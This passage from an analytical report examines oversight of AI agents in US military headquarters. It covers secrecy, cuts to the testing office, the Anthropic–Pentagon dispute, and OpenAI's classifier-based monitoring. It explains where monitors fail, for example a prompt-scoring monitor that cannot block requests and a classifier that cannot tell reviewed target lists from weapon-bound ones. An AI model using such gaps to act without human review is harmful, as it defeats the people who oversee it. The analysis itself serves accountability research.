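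NATO is a weak independent test because it uses an American company's product, and two American officers lead the team that introduced it. The caution of Vice Adm. Morley, a British officer, may be more typical of how the allies see the system. He told Janes that headquarters were only "at the foothills" of understanding it, and urged care over the data going in and coming out.

### What authority seems to depend on

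Comparing access with authority shows how loosely the two are connected.

| Software | Weight of the three limits | Access on the public record | What it may do without a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil agents | Light, with one approval at IL5 | Unclassified documents and data | Produce drafts |
| Maven and Agent Network | Heavy, but leaders push hard | Intelligence, targeting and some logistics data | Search for and rank options |
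| Army Cyber Command's agents | Lighter, on a network the command runs | The live network | Search, under daily supervision |
| Project Griffin (planned) | Lighter, on the same network | Security tools on the Army's network | Possibly block traffic and isolate computers |
| NATO's Maven | Heavy, with a separate accreditation board | NATO's classified network | Script exercises and play the enemy in them |

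Network defence is the only case where a military openly plans to let agents act on its own live systems. Light limits may partly explain this, but GenAI.mil also has light limits and its agents only produce drafts. Network defence is different because attacks can arrive faster than a person can read the alerts, and because the defender can reverse many of its own actions. If the defender blocks a harmless computer, it also tends to find out quickly because the user complains.

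A resupply order has few of these features. Trucks sent down the wrong road are slow to recall, and nobody may notice the mistake until the trucks stop. On most nights a captain has time to read the order. In a large war the captain may not, and logistics staff would then face the same pressure to automate as cyber defenders, whatever the security rules on their network.

A cleaner test will be possible if Google's agents reach the secret network, because the product and many of its users would be the same but the limits would be stricter. It would then be useful to compare how many agents on each network can write to another system, and how often a person changes the agents' output before it takes effect.

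## Whether secrecy also shields agents from scrutiny

Classification limits which records the planning agent can read, but it also prevents most of the people who might check the agent from seeing its orders and log. A university researcher without a clearance cannot test it, and a reporter is unlikely to find out if it sends a convoy down the wrong road. Few people are cleared to collect the figures needed to compare agents on the secret network with those on the unclassified one.

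### How errors go uncorrected

Sullivan, the West Point law professor who calls military AI "abnormal", cites secrecy as one reason. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and rejected applicants sue when hiring software discriminates. In both cases, someone outside the organisation finds the mistake and can force a correction.

Military secrecy hinders scrutiny at each stage. Classification often keeps outside evaluators from getting the data they need on how a system performed. A victim who sues may face limits on the government's liability, or the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. Judges also tend to defer to the executive's account, and Sullivan points out that officials have reasons to describe new technology as effective and lawful. Overly strict classification labels, which the ACME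 pilot is supposed to reduce, also hide material that never needed protection.

Suppose the planning agent sends trucks down the main road when the bridge is down, and a driver dies. The other drivers know about the bridge, but not that an agent wrote the order without the bridge report, because the agent's log and the report are both secret. American soldiers generally cannot sue the government over injuries from their service, so a court is unlikely to examine how the order was written.

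Sullivan adds that even insiders struggle to recognise errors in war. Military researchers blamed misidentification for about half of civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012, and analysts tend to see what they expect. This difficulty has less to do with secrecy, since the people who made those mistakes presumably had the clearances they needed. But it makes outside review more valuable, because an outsider has less reason to call a doubtful decision a success.

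Secrecy does not prevent all scrutiny. Journalists used satellite images and officials willing to talk to reconstruct much of what went wrong in Minab, where a school was destroyed and many children died. They would not notice a less visible failure, such as a convoy arriving six hours late. Hegseth's January strategy also has classified annexes on "special initiatives", so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these put agents in a headquarters.

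### Whether cleared inspectors can fill the gap

Secrecy still leaves some people able to scrutinize agents. Members of the armed services committees can receive classified briefings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has staff with clearances, and so do the Pentagon's inspector general and its testers. An inspector who could read a planning agent's log would learn far more than an academic relying on press releases. This oversight can work in principle, but only if enough of these people have time to do it.

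The Pentagon's main independent testers work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included the M16 rifle's failures in Vietnam. In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth cut the office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, according to Steckler.

Some accounts describe a smaller cut because they count different people. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) counts only civilian posts, which fell from 126 (20 of them vacant) to 30. By January 2026 the office had grown back to 45 civilian posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*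 (2026).

Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without any effect on safety. GAO found that the reorganisation reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told the auditors they had to take on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some had ended or merged. Even so, the average load rose from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six, and was still almost four after the number of posts later increased.

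For testing secret systems, losing secure rooms may matter as much as losing staff. In August 2026 Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth in which members of both armed services committees cite GAO's finding that the reorganisation restricted testers' access to the secure rooms where they handle the most sensitive material. GAO has asked whether the testing office needs more of this space and an explicit duty to oversee classified programmes.

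These cuts are stronger evidence about missiles than about planning agents, because the office oversees weapon systems and software that drafts fuel orders would probably never have reached its oversight list. Its cyber assessment programme, probably the work closest to a headquarters network, went from ten posts to five and then back to nine. The figures for fast-track programmes, which let the services field new technology sooner, are more worrying. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes were on the oversight list, and GAO noted concerns that the services might be using this route to avoid operational testing. A sponsor rushing to field an agent would probably look for a similar route.

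Congress depends on what the Pentagon tells it, so even a senator with every clearance may not know to ask about an agent that nobody has mentioned. In October 2025 Hegseth ordered staff to send all communication with Congress through one office, Steckler reports. The testing office also missed a deadline to explain the effects of its own cuts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and by the end of July 2026 its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

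GAO finished its audit in about six months and published its findings. So scrutiny by auditors with security clearances still works when Congress asks for it. But there appears to be no public sign of a similar audit of AI agents in headquarters.

### What an AI company can see

The company that built the model might also act as a check, because it knows the model's weaknesses better than most inspectors do. How much it can see depends on where the model runs and who operates the software around it. On an ordinary commercial service, the company runs the servers, so its software can screen each request, block some of them and quickly replace the model. In an isolated installation, the company hands over a finished model, the customer or a contractor runs it, and the company receives no data back. A classified cloud can work either way, because its servers have no connection to the public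 internet but the company's cleared employees may still operate the safety software on them.

Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon was close to the isolated kind, although the model ran on contractors' platforms. The details are public only because Anthropic sued. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company supplies a special version of its model, called Claude Gov, but cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor on the system scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company also cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before use. Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut it.

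If the planning agent had run on Claude Gov, Anthropic could not have discovered the night desk's half-hour rule or a breach of its own usage policy, which the court describes as a purely contractual limit.

### The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits

That policy led to the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

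Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a person, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also thought that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it preferred one.

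The Pentagon's main objection was about who should set such limits. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Emil Michael said the Pentagon would not let one company add its own policies to what Congress has passed. He also had a practical complaint. In a court declaration, he recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander under attack would hardly have time to do that. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter technology is a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

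There is a strong democratic argument that an elected government should decide how its army fights, and that a company's limits can change with its management. But voters and most members of Congress can enforce limits only if they find out how the Pentagon uses the software, and secrecy makes that difficult. The fear of interference looks weaker after the court case, because Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, although it could still have refused to supply the next one.

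Security approval did not settle any of this. While the usage limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude was approved for work at IL4 and IL5. Officials had recorded no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2026.

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. The complaint was based on a comment an unnamed executive had made to a software contractor. The court record does not show what the concern was, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. A supplier that cannot see what its model is doing has little choice but to ask, and the Pentagon held the question against Anthropic, which may well lead other suppliers not to ask.

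The August and September rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern separate designations under separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In August, Judge Rita Lin found unlawful retaliation and wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September, the appeals court found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Earlier in the case, it had declined to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

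That reluctance fits Sullivan's account of judges who defer. Lin's ruling is evidence against it, since the court made the government produce its reasons and found them weak. But Anthropic could afford lawyers and already knew it had a grievance, while a dead driver's family might have neither advantage.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI says it will enforce these limits by supplying its models only through the cloud, running the safety system itself and keeping employees with security clearances involved.

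| | Claude Gov, from the court record | OpenAI's classified service, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Scores the risk of prompts but cannot block them | Classifiers (programs that screen the model's use), which OpenAI runs and updates |
| What the company can check | Neither prompts nor scores | Whether users cross its limits |
| Company staff | Respond to the Pentagon's feedback | Engineers and safety researchers with clearances |
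| Basis of the usage limits | Contract | Contract and safety system |

If this works as described, it improves what the company can see. But the right-hand column describes a plan that OpenAI published when it announced the deal. OpenAI's statement does not specify whether employees can read classified prompts or only the classifiers' results. Secrecy would also bind those employees, so they could warn cleared colleagues about misuse but not the public.

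OpenAI goes further and says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because that would require "edge deployment", meaning a model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link, but a weapon with a working link could take instructions from a distant server. Steckler describes Ukrainian drones that pilots steer through fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming, and in principle software could send the commands instead.

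*Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) cites an unnamed source who says that much of the work before a strike, including identifying and tracking targets, also happens in the cloud. Supplying OpenAI's models only through the cloud therefore makes one kind of autonomous weapon hard to build with them, but leaves others possible.

The contract's wording does not close this gap. The passages OpenAI has published allow the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes". They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the clause forbids only what other rules already forbid. The main such rule, Directive 3000.09, sets a standard of "appropriate" human judgement, which Steckler calls loose by design.

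OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if they change later. The published passages give the directive's date in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control mentions policy without a date. The full contract is not public, and another passage may settle whether later changes would apply. This matters because the president ordered an update of the directive in June. The sentence on testing requires "rigorous" checks before deployment, and the Pentagon now has fewer people to oversee them.

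The safety system is probably better protection than the contract, because a refusal doesn't depend on anyone discovering the misuse afterwards. Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the Pentagon objected to suppliers governing operations through usage policies, but not to models refusing requests. Amodei, who heads a rival company that had just lost the work, called the system "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. A classifier has to recognise a forbidden use from the information available to it, and a request to rank twenty sets of coordinates may look the same whether an officer will review the list or a weapon will act on it.

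OpenAI's statement does not mention planning agents. The closest passage covers other "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker", again under existing rules. No such rule covers convoy orders, so the half-hour rule would not breach the contract. A classifier would process harmless fuel figures and a draft order, but could not detect whether the captain had opened the draft. An OpenAI engineer working beside the night desk might notice. Even if the company objected, it could end the contract only if the Pentagon had broken its terms. Replacing its models could also be slow, since replacing Anthropic's took more than six months.

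### Unapproved tools

Slow approval could also reduce scrutiny if staff tire of waiting and use software that nobody has reviewed. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, calls this "shadow" adoption and warns that commanders may not know what data such tools expose or how they affect decisions. An approved agent at least has an authorizing official and usually a log. If an officer gets a resupply plan from a public chatbot and types it into the tasking system, the record will show only the officer's order.

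The best-documented precedent for staff using unapproved AI is Ukrainian soldiers' use of Telegram and WhatsApp, which they found convenient for coordination. In September 2024, Ukraine's government banned Telegram on state-issued devices over fears that Russia could exploit it. American soldiers took up commercial GPS receivers in a similar way in the 1990s, before the armed forces had standard training for them. Both cases show that troops will adopt a useful tool without permission, but neither involves AI or provides a measure of the effect of slow approval. There appears to be no public count of how often American staff use unapproved AI.

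Approval delays are also only one possible cause. The official who complained about GenAI.mil in September already had an approved tool, but got faster results from Claude at home. It is not clear whether the work at home involved official material. A quicker ATO would not have helped much if the approved tool was still not as good and lacked the connections the official wanted.

Unapproved tools are also limited, because a public chatbot's answer has authority only once a person copies it out. The risk to secrets is greater, since someone in a hurry may describe a classified situation to the chatbot in their own words.

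Kreps recommends giving staff vetted tools for common tasks, which would help whatever the cause. She would also have units report the unapproved tools they still use, so that commanders know which ones are shaping their plans. Such reporting depends on how the headquarters treats those who come forward, because if the first captain to admit using an unapproved tool loses a promotion over it, the next will probably keep quiet.
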